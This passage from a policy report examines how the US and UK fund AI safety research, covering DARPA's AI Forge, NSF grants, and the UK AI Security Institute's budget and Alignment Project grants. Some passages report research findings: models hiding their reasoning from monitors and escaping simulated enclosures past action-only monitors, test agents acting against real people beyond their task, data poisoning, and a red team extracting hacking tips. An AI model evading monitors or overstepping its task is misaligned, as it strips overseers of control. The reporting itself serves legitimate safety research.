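| $10 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| $310 billion (1% of US GDP for one year) | 31,000 | 1 in 110 |

The first three break-even thresholds look very low, and they would be lower if the calculations counted the lives of foreigners. But a low threshold is not evidence that a programme will meet it. Research that also makes AI more powerful could raise the risk, and then no budget would break even. The same calculations can also justify work on pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war, so a finance ministry still has to ask where the next billion would do the most good.

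In October 2025, RAND, a large American policy research organisation, published a report on what must be true for spending on AI risks to justify its cost. In March 2026 it published a break-even study of a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) is a public discussion page about that study.

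Losses smaller than extinction are also worth preventing. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, expects "normal" AI accidents, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, whatever safety devices people install. Jackson describes plausible AI incidents that cost anything from millions to billions of dollars. None would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could offset a large part of what a country gains from AI.

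A research programme could also pay for itself by preventing accidents. Preventing ten accidents that would each cost $1 billion would cover a $10 billion budget, even for a voter who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense. Because accidents leave records, an agency could estimate what the research achieved by comparing losses over several years in industries that adopted a new safeguard with losses in industries that didn't.

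Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the US government to estimate the costs of disasters that have never happened, as it has long required insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. That would give officials a better idea of how much a disaster might cost, but they would still have to guess how far research would reduce the chance of it.

### A third of the budget

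A simpler rule sets safety spending as a share of all AI research spending. In October 2023, participants in the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety work in at least the same proportion. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a similar appeal to companies and public funders in the journal *Science* in May 2024.

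The one-third share reflects a judgement that safety deserves an effort comparable to the effort to make AI more powerful. It isn't based on an estimate of the risk. This is a weakness, but it is also a large part of the proposal's appeal, because a parliament can vote for a third without first agreeing on the risk of extinction.

CSIS puts United States federal spending on non-defence AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so a third would be about $1.1 billion. In the past, robustness received about 6% of the National Science Foundation's AI money a year and interpretability about 2%, according to *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. Fairness, at about 2%, and privacy, which had risen to about 5%, bring the total to about 15%, less than half of the third that the rule requires.

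Companies also spend far less than a third on safety, if Anthropic is typical. It devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, which would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third, though compute is an imperfect measure of spending. Proposals for a fixed share now mainly concern compute, such as the one from the AI Futures Project.

The one-third rule is a flawed way to set a public budget because it ties safety funding to total government spending on AI research rather than to the danger. If Congress had met the $32 billion target that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence set for fiscal 2026, a third would have been $10.7 billion. But private companies build the frontier models, so the danger from those models would have been much the same whether or not Congress met the target. A government that cut its research on AI for farming would also have to cut its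 safety research, for no good reason. Unless the total grows, reaching a third also means taking money from other AI research, some of it useful for medicine or science.

Still, $1.1 billion is a sensible order of magnitude for a country without a better estimate. It is about 0.0035% of GDP, so it would be worth spending even under much weaker assumptions than Jones's, and it is small enough for officials to stop if the results are poor.

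### Paying for a different kind of AI

Carchidi (2026) bases the New Lines proposal, *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, on the argument that the performance of today's models can't be guaranteed. They make mistakes that their operators can't predict, and they may answer the same question differently on different days. That is tolerable when a model drafts an email, but not in a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant, where a failure would hurt people or the environment.

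One of Carchidi's examples is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street because the traffic lights were out. Carchidi also cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who points out that military drones went through 30 years of sustained research before wide use and generative AI went through none. Companies skipped the middle stage of development, in which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions, and left their customers to find the faults.

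Carchidi wants the government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses. These systems combine a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit rules and logic. The hope is that people can read and check the rules. A network might recognise the objects on a runway, while written rules determine whether a plane may land. The National Science Foundation would also spend $80 million to $100 million over five years on an institute for a single application, and US CAISI would help to develop ways of testing the new systems.

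The total is a little over $300 million a year, or about 9% of federal non-defence AI research. If the idea works, it could bring AI to hospitals and power grids that can't responsibly use it now. But a rule can only protect against situations someone thought to describe. Even a perfectly checked landing rule won't help if the network misclassifies a fuel truck as a shadow.

The bigger problem is that people are already using a different kind of AI. A guarantee for a new kind of flight controller doesn't show whether a frontier model is deceiving its users or helping someone build a weapon. The programme would protect the public from frontier models only if companies switched to the new design, and they won't switch unless its abilities are also competitive. A government could count this programme towards its one-third target, and cover more than a quarter of the $1.1 billion, without learning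 anything about the models that worry Jones. The programme seems reasonable for a transport or energy ministry to fund, but a poor substitute for research on frontier models.

### Whether the field could use the money

Researchers could not spend 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, on AI safety. That is about twice what the US government spends each year on research and development of every kind, which is nearly $150 billion according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026). Estimates of the return on that existing research also vary widely with the method and data used. Economists have had far more evidence to work with there than they have for AI safety, so the prospects for measuring η soon look poor.

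A budget of $1.1 billion is harder to judge. FAR.AI's commitments come to roughly $1 million for each researcher it planned to employ. At that rate, $1.1 billion would pay for about 1,100 researchers, and 1% of GDP for more than 300,000. O'Brien and colleagues found 515 people to invite to their survey, though they weren't trying to count the whole field. A public programme on this scale would have to train many of its own researchers.

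More than 3,700 people applied to the policy fellowship whose latest intake is announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A technical programme, however, needs people who can design an experiment on a large model and notice when the result is wrong. Beginners learn that from experienced researchers, who are scarce and whom AI companies pay very well. If funding grows faster than the number of researchers, much of it will go into higher salaries or move the same people from one employer to another. Foundations are also expanding and looking for many of the same people.

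The usual ways of funding science would make this worse. IFP, another Washington think tank, points out that most federal science funding goes to individual researchers for short, separate projects. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health is worth about $600,000 in total over three to five years. Spending $1.1 billion in grants of that size would take more than 1,800 new grants a year, and the panels judging them would need the same experts who were supposed to do the research. IFP favours larger teams with stable funding and their own computing resources.

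Some areas can absorb money much faster. A good team that gets ten times as much compute can start larger experiments almost at once. Projects to secure data centres and supply chains can hire engineers from other industries, who don't need a background in alignment. A budget that spends heavily on these areas could reach $1.1 billion fairly soon, while one made up of university grants would take years.

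Growing a research budget too fast also causes problems later. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired staff and built laboratories because they expected more growth. When the growth stopped, many more scientists were competing for grants, and far more of them failed to get one. A safety budget that began at $100 million and grew by 60% a year would pass $1 billion after five years, about when the first doctoral students it funded were finishing.

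## The United States: from small science grants to AI Forge

The National Science Foundation (NSF) doesn't publish how much of its AI money goes to safety. The Federation of American Scientists tried to estimate the amount from the agency's public grants database for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they give an idea of where American public funding started.

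### Sorting five years of grants

The Federation's researchers searched the grants of NSF's computing directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. The researchers picked 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted them by hand. They counted grants for interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy as "trustworthy AI". They classed other AI grants as general capabilities or as applications, such as using machine learning to study rainfall.

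This sorting produced the 6% for robustness and 2% for interpretability. Together, the four categories received 10–15% of the AI money in a typical year. Including projects with trustworthiness as a secondary aim raises the five-year figure to roughly 18%. The share didn't grow over the period, even though the national AI research plans of 2016 and 2019 both made trustworthiness a priority. NSF spent only about $20 million a year on programmes devoted to the subject, out of nearly $800 million for all AI research.

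All these shares are rough. If half of the 500 abstracts were about AI, interpretability's 2% would be about five grants of average size, too few to distinguish 2% from 3%. An abstract may also leave out some of a project's aims, and reasonable people could classify the same abstract differently. The Federation warns against treating its estimates as exact.

The categories are a bigger limitation for anyone interested in frontier models. A robustness grant in 2019 might have funded work on helping image classifiers cope with fog, which is useful but doesn't help determine whether an AI agent will deceive its users. The sample also ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

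The Federation advised NSF to create more dedicated programmes and to consider asking every AI applicant how their project would contribute to trustworthy AI. The dedicated programmes seem like the better idea, because almost any applicant can write a paragraph about trustworthiness and reviewers would soon be reading hundreds of similar answers.

### A programme that lasted two rounds

NSF had already begun one dedicated programme. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), appeared in February, with deadlines in May and the following January. NSF wanted research on systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe, which is a much stricter goal than better average performance. It also wanted research on ways to monitor such systems for unsafe behaviour.

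NSF announced $10.9 million for the research, and ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, reported that it would go to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Some of the work involved distributional reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which action brings the best result on average. The distributional kind also learns how much the results vary, so it can avoid an action that usually works but occasionally ends in a crash. Other researchers planned to take systems that perceive their surroundings and train them to follow a written specification. These projects seem more useful for robots and vehicles than for chatbots, although the programme was also open to work on generative AI.

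NSF ran the programme with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. That equals nearly half of the announced awards, so the public contribution may have been much smaller than the announced total. The arrangement is also a small counterexample to the worry that public money drives out private money, because a foundation gave money to a government agency to distribute, presumably because NSF already had reviewers and connections with universities.

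NSF has since archived the programme, whose last deadline was in January 2024. Two rounds can produce some good papers, but they are too few to build a field, because a student who began a doctorate on one of these grants will probably have to find further funding elsewhere.

### The Action Plan and AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, is mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI. In one sentence on page 9, it also calls for a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. DARPA would lead the programme, together with NSF and US CAISI.

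DARPA and NSF jointly developed the resulting programme, AI Forge, in close collaboration with US CAISI. DARPA issued the request to universities and supplies the programme manager, Matthew Marge. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a set of problems, and on 1 June DARPA published 15 of them, five in each area, in *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers.

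One of the interpretability challenges is to find out what causes a model's behaviour. Many current methods can only show that some feature of the input mattered to a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism produced the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress, so that an operator can predict failures. This is close to the slow work that the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have partly moved away from. DARPA is betting that universities can still make progress on it. It asks for testable claims, which is a sensible precaution against explanations that merely sound right.

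DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, so the term covers much of what other researchers call alignment as well as controllability. One challenge is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. For example, a model planning deliveries might detect that two of its orders conflict and ask which one to follow. The threshold for asking is hard to set, because a model that asks too often is of little use, and one that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation won't ask.

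Poisoned training data is a central challenge in robustness. Developers train models on more internet material than anyone can check, and an attacker who plants even a small number of files might create a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA accepts that guaranteeing clean data is probably impossible. It wants training methods that limit the influence of any suspect data, and tests that reveal the damage even when nobody can find the files responsible.

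DARPA set out the terms in *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information to universities. It expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to one year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Only American universities, including military academies, could respond, and they had to be willing to share the intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under an open-source licence.

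A one-year project is very short for a university, where a doctorate takes about five years and recruiting a good postdoctoral researcher can take six months. The money therefore suits existing groups that can turn their current work towards one of the challenges. It will do much less to create new groups, which the field is short of.

### What has happened since June

DARPA says nearly 130 universities answered the request. By late August 2026, the programme's research forum had 129 participating institutions. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers it, and the software company GovSignals runs its website.

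GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the rules. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. The programme's Governing Council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, whereas in a classic DARPA programme a single manager picks the teams. Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and after twelve months each team demonstrates its results to the council.

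In the first round, a project's budget could not exceed $1.5 million including overheads, half of the $3 million that DARPA had mentioned in June. Researchers get cloud computing on top of that, with no fixed limit, and DARPA has also promised them access to frontier-scale models. That access may not include the models' internal numbers, because applicants had to estimate the "model credits" they would need, and credits usually buy only a model's answers. Researchers studying the causes of a model's behaviour need the internal numbers, so unless a company opens its model to them, they will have to study one that anyone can download.

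Each university may submit only one abstract per round. This gives Dakota State as many chances as MIT and keeps the number of applications manageable. But a university with six strong safety groups has to hold back five of them, and its administrators may choose based on professors' defence contacts rather than the quality of their ideas.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* confirms that the first round had closed by late August. The forum listed no active projects at that point. DARPA's programme page names no winners and gives no total budget, so it is too early to judge the research and impossible to say exactly how large the programme is.

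The research agenda has advanced faster than the funding. By the autumn, the forum's site had a new list of nine challenges in four areas for the second round. The table compares it with the first list.

| Area | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behaviour; failures after long tasks; automated explanations; the behaviour of agents; evaluating AI-made science | Predicting failures; establishing what caused them |
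| Control | Steering models; tracing a system's components; containing agents; correcting them as they work; tests that predict real performance | Enforcing limits; keeping models steerable when goals change; controlling AI that does its own research |
| Robustness | Poisoned data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Attackers who adapt; working through an attack and recovering |
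| Assurance | Not a separate area | Checking science beyond human expertise; maintaining the evidence that a system is fit for use |

DARPA had promised to revise the list every six months and did so early. The list now has a separate challenge on AI systems that carry out their own research. GovSignals' updated *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* says the organisers promised the next schedule for 23 October. The early revision partly answers the complaint that government research agendas are out of date before anyone can act on them. But if the first projects start around the end of 2026, their results will be due about two and a half years after the Action Plan, when the models available at the time of its writing will be long obsolete.

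### A small programme beside a shrinking science budget

DARPA hasn't published a total, so the best way to estimate the programme's size is from the number of projects. If "several" means ten a year, each at the first-round limit of $1.5 million, the total would be $15 million a year, plus computing. That is slightly less than the $20 million a year that NSF's dedicated programmes were spending around 2022, and about a seventieth of the $1.1 billion that the one-third rule would require. AI Forge may therefore have no more money than the old grants did, though it has far more political backing.

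The White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, including research at defence agencies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The $15 million is about half of one percent of that. The total share for safety is certainly higher, because other agencies also fund work on security and reliability, but the government doesn't give a figure for it.

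Ordinary NSF grants may still be a larger source of money for safety research than AI Forge. The agency invests over $700 million a year in AI research, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. If robustness and interpretability together still receive 8% of that, as the Federation's sample suggests they once did, they get about $56 million, nearly four times the cost of ten AI Forge projects. This is only a rough guess, because the 8% figure is at least four years old and comes from one directorate. If it is roughly right, cutting NSF's AI grants by a quarter would remove about as much safety research as AI Forge adds.

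In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that overall federal funding for scientific research is set to fall in 2027. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that lawmakers also asked him about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money, and thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the change, saying that too few grants now go to unconventional ideas and that NSF would still award its money on merit.

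AI itself is well funded in the same budget. At the hearing, Kratsios pledged $5 billion from NSF, NASA and other agencies for using AI in science. In October the White House announced over $6 billion in science initiatives, including $2.4 billion for the consortium behind the Genesis Mission, the administration's main effort to speed up discoveries with AI (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). That $2.4 billion would pay for 1,600 AI Forge projects at the first-round limit. Most of this money will make AI more useful to scientists, and little of it is likely to go to finding out when the AI is wrong, although AI Forge has a challenge on that.

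It is not clear that US CAISI can make up the difference. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an executive order of September 2026 promoted the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties but gives no budget. The duties include testing American and foreign models for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, writing voluntary guidelines with companies, and helping to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

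US CAISI's long list of duties doesn't include making research grants, though it does publish some research of its own, including work on how AI agents cheat in tests. Without a budget figure, outsiders can't tell whether it can carry out all of these duties properly, or how much time its staff can spare for advising AI Forge. Congress could settle this at little cost by requiring US CAISI to publish its budget.

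### What a national-security purpose leaves out

DARPA's case for AI Forge is a version of the market-failure argument, in which companies neglect the needs of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. These agencies and forces need AI that works with old equipment, meets strict certification rules and stays reliable when a mistake can kill people. Solving those problems brings companies little immediate profit. Universities will work on them, but usually lack the computing power and the contact with people who would use the results. According to DARPA's announcement, the research needs both great scale and close attention to a mission, which neither companies nor universities can easily manage alone. The government would pay for the risky early stage in the hope that companies will invest in whatever works.

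Most of the chosen topics are not specific to the military. Hospitals also want to know why an AI system failed after a long series of reasonable-looking steps, and banks also face attackers who adapt. Several of the challenges are close to areas that respondents to O'Brien and colleagues ranked near the top, such as monitoring agents and testing for deception. On this evidence, the worry that defence money will produce research useful only for defence looks exaggerated.

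None of the 15 challenges covers fairness, one of the Federation's four categories, and those that touch on privacy mostly concern stopping agents from leaking sensitive or classified data. The challenges also leave out people who use a model that follows instructions to do harm. DARPA treats control as making a system follow its operator's intent, but better control makes the system more dangerous if the operator is a criminal or an official acting illegally. US CAISI's weapons and hacking tests cover some misuse, but a university team that wanted to study misuse would struggle to fit the work into AI Forge.

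DARPA has also settled some questions that a civilian funder might have left open. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after they enter service, which gives an enemy a continuing chance to corrupt them. DARPA assumes that the benefits of such systems "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make them secure. That may be true on a battlefield, but whether anyone should use such a system is also a safety question, and a team paid to secure one has little reason to conclude that it shouldn't be used.

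The same attitude affects how the programme measures success. DARPA's stated working hypothesis is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. That would be a benefit if the systems were reliable. However, research that makes each system safer can still increase the total danger if it persuades people to put AI in charge of much riskier things, just as better brakes can encourage faster driving. DARPA does want users' confidence to rest on evidence, and the new assurance challenges should help. It would be a good early sign if a project reported that a system was unfit for its mission and was then funded again.

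The companies also have influence over the programme. Eight of them helped to choose the problems, while DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no academics. DARPA also told universities that advisers from AI companies might read their submissions, and it advertises the programme to the companies as a chance to use the "brainpower" of the country's best university researchers. Companies already monitor agents on a large scale, so the public may end up paying for monitoring work that the companies would have done themselves. This risk is much smaller for research into the causes of a model's behaviour, because two leading companies have been moving away from it.

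National laboratories can't take part in the programme. Nonprofit groups such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research can't lead a project, though a university may bring in outside partners if Riverside Research approves. Some of the country's most experienced safety researchers therefore can't apply in their own right. Building the programme around universities helps train students, but one-year projects are too short to make good use of that advantage.

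Foreign researchers face more obstacles. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. In June, DARPA expected to apply that limit to all key research staff, but the later rules in GovSignals allow someone on a temporary work visa to serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must still submit a written justification, an additional government form and two identity documents, and get approval before the pitch stage. Many doctoral students in American computer science departments come from abroad, and a professor who is short of time may leave them off the team to avoid this process.

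Some of these rules make sense for secret work, but AI Forge funds what the government classes as fundamental research, which scientists normally publish. The winners should also release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone who obtains the software use, change and share it. The licence doesn't require a team to put its software online, and DARPA would do well to require that too. A laboratory in Nairobi or Seoul could then use the tools for free, but it would still need its own funder to pay its researchers.

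## The United Kingdom: a state institute and a grant fund

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own staff who test models and study their risks, and it also gives grants to outside researchers, including through a £27 million fund for alignment. In the United States, separate bodies do the testing and the funding. CAISI tests frontier models, while AI Forge and the National Science Foundation pay universities for research.

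### Researchers on the government payroll

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One team tries to get past models' safeguards and shares what it finds with the companies so that they can fix the problems. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

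AISI has no regulatory power. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and they don't tell it how they trained them. So far its reputation has been enough to get it access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. One of the main arguments for public funding is that the research gets published, and this argument applies only to the research AISI releases.

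AISI's first grants went to 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as hospitals, financial markets and power grids. In March 2025 it opened the Challenge Fund, worth £5 million in total according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Under the terms on the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, each project can receive between £50,000 and £200,000, and shortlisted applicants work on their full proposals with an AISI researcher. The published timetable allows about ten weeks from the first application to a decision, so a government can award research grants fairly quickly. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit with no savings may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

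People who test models are well placed to help choose grants, because breaking safeguards shows them which problems are still unsolved and helps them tell when a proposal repeats something that has already failed. The institute can then use the grantees' results in its own tests. The drawback is that the grants depend on a small number of people, who may leave and whose interests will influence what gets funded.

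### The budget

In October 2025 the science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) published a budget for AISI of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. DSIT said this was enough to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about a sixth less than £66 million did in 2025/26. The government was therefore planning a gradual real-terms cut while the companies AISI tests were growing rapidly.

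On 24 October 2026 the finance ministry announced an extra £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The New York Times had earlier reported £360 million in government funding, which seems to be the total from AISI's founding to 2030. If so, the new total is £480 million.

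The same newspaper put US CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million. AISI's £60 million is worth about $80 million, eight times as much, though the UK has a fifth of the US population. A budget of £100 million would be roughly 0.0033% of British GDP, almost the same share as the $1.1 billion that the one-third rule implies for the United States. But much of AISI's budget pays for testing and advice to ministers, so it spends less on research than this comparison suggests.

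### What the money buys

A December 2026 report is a good example of AISI's own research. Companies often use AI models to monitor AI agents. These monitors read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans, and the agent is "monitorable" to the extent that they can catch it misbehaving.

In May 2026 AISI published a paper on how monitoring might become harder. Its researchers then tracked the relevant properties in their pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals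 when asked to do so. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did.

This is close to an ideal case for public research. A company could run the same tests on its own models, and Anthropic's interpretability team has also noticed that newer models do more unwritten reasoning. But no company can test its rivals' unreleased models, so only an outsider with access to several companies' models can tell whether this is happening across the industry. The result is also unwelcome to anyone selling AI agents, because a common safeguard is getting weaker and nothing else can yet fully replace it.

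In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. The tests are dangerous without this kind of engineering, so AISI will probably have to spend some of the extra £120 million on it, even though it produces no research papers.

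### Sixty grants from 800 applications

AISI launched its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. This was a substantial sum for the field at the time. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.

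Researchers had until 10 September 2025 to apply. The winners were announced on 20 February 2026, by which time new backers had brought the fund to £27 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. About one application in eight was shortlisted, and 59% of the shortlisted proposals won a grant. The average grant was £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. That might pay for a team of two for two years. The average in cash could be lower, because the £27 million may include donated computing.

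The winners work in only eight countries, so at least 34 other countries had applicants but no winners. AISI judged proposals partly on the team's ability to carry them out, which is reasonable but favours places that already have experienced teams. An open worldwide competition can find good researchers anywhere, but it will do little to build the field where it is weak.

Three of the projects show how broad the fund is. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also records the source of its information and how far to trust it, so that it can distinguish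 fact from opinion.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI. Part of their project is to work out when forgetting makes an AI system easier to control, and how much less useful it makes the system. A developer can decide exactly what a system remembers, whereas an employer can't make a worker forget a conversation. Collusion between two systems might be harder, for example, if one couldn't recall their earlier dealings.

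At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

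This last project is close to the area that came last in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, but the survey had a two-year horizon, so the low ranking doesn't make the project a mistake. A more serious concern is that the work could also advance AI capabilities. The Stanford team will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, and a positive result would be useful to every AI developer.

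AISI has described the aims of these three projects, but not their findings. They started in 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

Companies, foundations and investors, as well as government, contribute to the £27 million Alignment Project. The table combines the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with later statements.

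| Backer | Contribution | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and other public bodies, including Canadian and Australian partners | Grants and staff | No full breakdown |
| OpenAI | Money | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | Unspecified support | Not stated |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Computing | Not stated |
| Foundations and investors, including Schmidt Sciences | Grants and venture capital | Not stated |

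OpenAI provided 21% of the total, so governments provided at most 79%. If the £27 million also includes £5 million of Amazon's credits, that limit falls to 61%. The true share must be lower in either case, because the other private backers also contributed. AISI could easily publish the full breakdown, and it should, because taxpayers and grantees have an interest in knowing who is paying.

OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 grants of average size. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection and only lets AISI fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. This is sensible, because a donor who arrives after the review has little chance to influence which proposals are chosen. OpenAI also says it funds outside researchers because it thinks AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of exploratory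 and theoretical research. That is useful support for the market-failure argument, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to make it.

The choice of projects suggests that AI companies haven't captured the fund. Scientist AI is an alternative to the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and AISI has continued to expose weaknesses in both companies' models. The advisory board has closer personal connections, since Zico Kolter is also on OpenAI's board and Bengio's nonprofit won a grant. These connections don't necessarily mean that anyone judged a friend's application, because the advisers guide the fund's overall direction, while separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Publishing the rules on conflicts of interest would settle the matter. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, set a good example by selling a stake in Anthropic after joining, which turned out to cost him a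 great deal of money.

AISI's dependence on access to models is a bigger threat to its independence than OpenAI's £5.6 million. If OpenAI withdrew its money, the fund would lose a fifth of its total. Without access to the leading companies' unreleased models, AISI could not have written the December report, and it has no legal power to make the companies keep sharing them. It may therefore hesitate to publish something that would infuriate a company, even if nobody makes a threat.

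The dependence is also growing elsewhere in the British programme. In October 2026 the government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a company less than their list price, so the companies may not be giving up more than the taxpayer. But a lab that plans its work around free access to two companies' models will find it hard to do without those models.

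### The second round and the team that left

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 grants in February, it promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. Later in 2026, it changed the notice in *The Alignment Project* to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason in the notice.

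The most likely explanation is that many of the people who ran the fund had left. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as a research director in December 2023. Irving started work in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave a family move back to the San Francisco Bay Area as the reason for leaving, called AISI a favourite job, and promised to stay on as an adviser. In June 2026 Irving and six others launched a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Two of the six, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and more researchers from that team joined the nonprofit. The other four founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

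Sequent argues in its launch post that research at AI companies is unlikely to provide confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. The founders want to combine theory with experiments and use AI heavily to speed up both. They decided against joining a company, partly because if alignment turns out to be very hard, "we might need to yell". They don't explain why the work couldn't stay at AISI, but they wanted to grow to 40 to 80 people within two years and raise at least $100 million, which would have been difficult inside an institute whose entire budget is £60 million a year.

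They got more than that within weeks, when Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, committing $160 million to Resolution in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks this into $108 million of base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. At October's exchange rate the grant is worth about £120 million, the same as the government's extra money for AISI and more than four times the whole Alignment Project. It is also far larger than the £15 million public fund whose launch had been big news in the field a year earlier.

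The comparison of speed is slightly unfair to AISI, which had to assess 800 proposals from people it mostly didn't know, while Coefficient Giving was backing a famous researcher. Open competitions take time because they give a chance to applicants the funder doesn't know.

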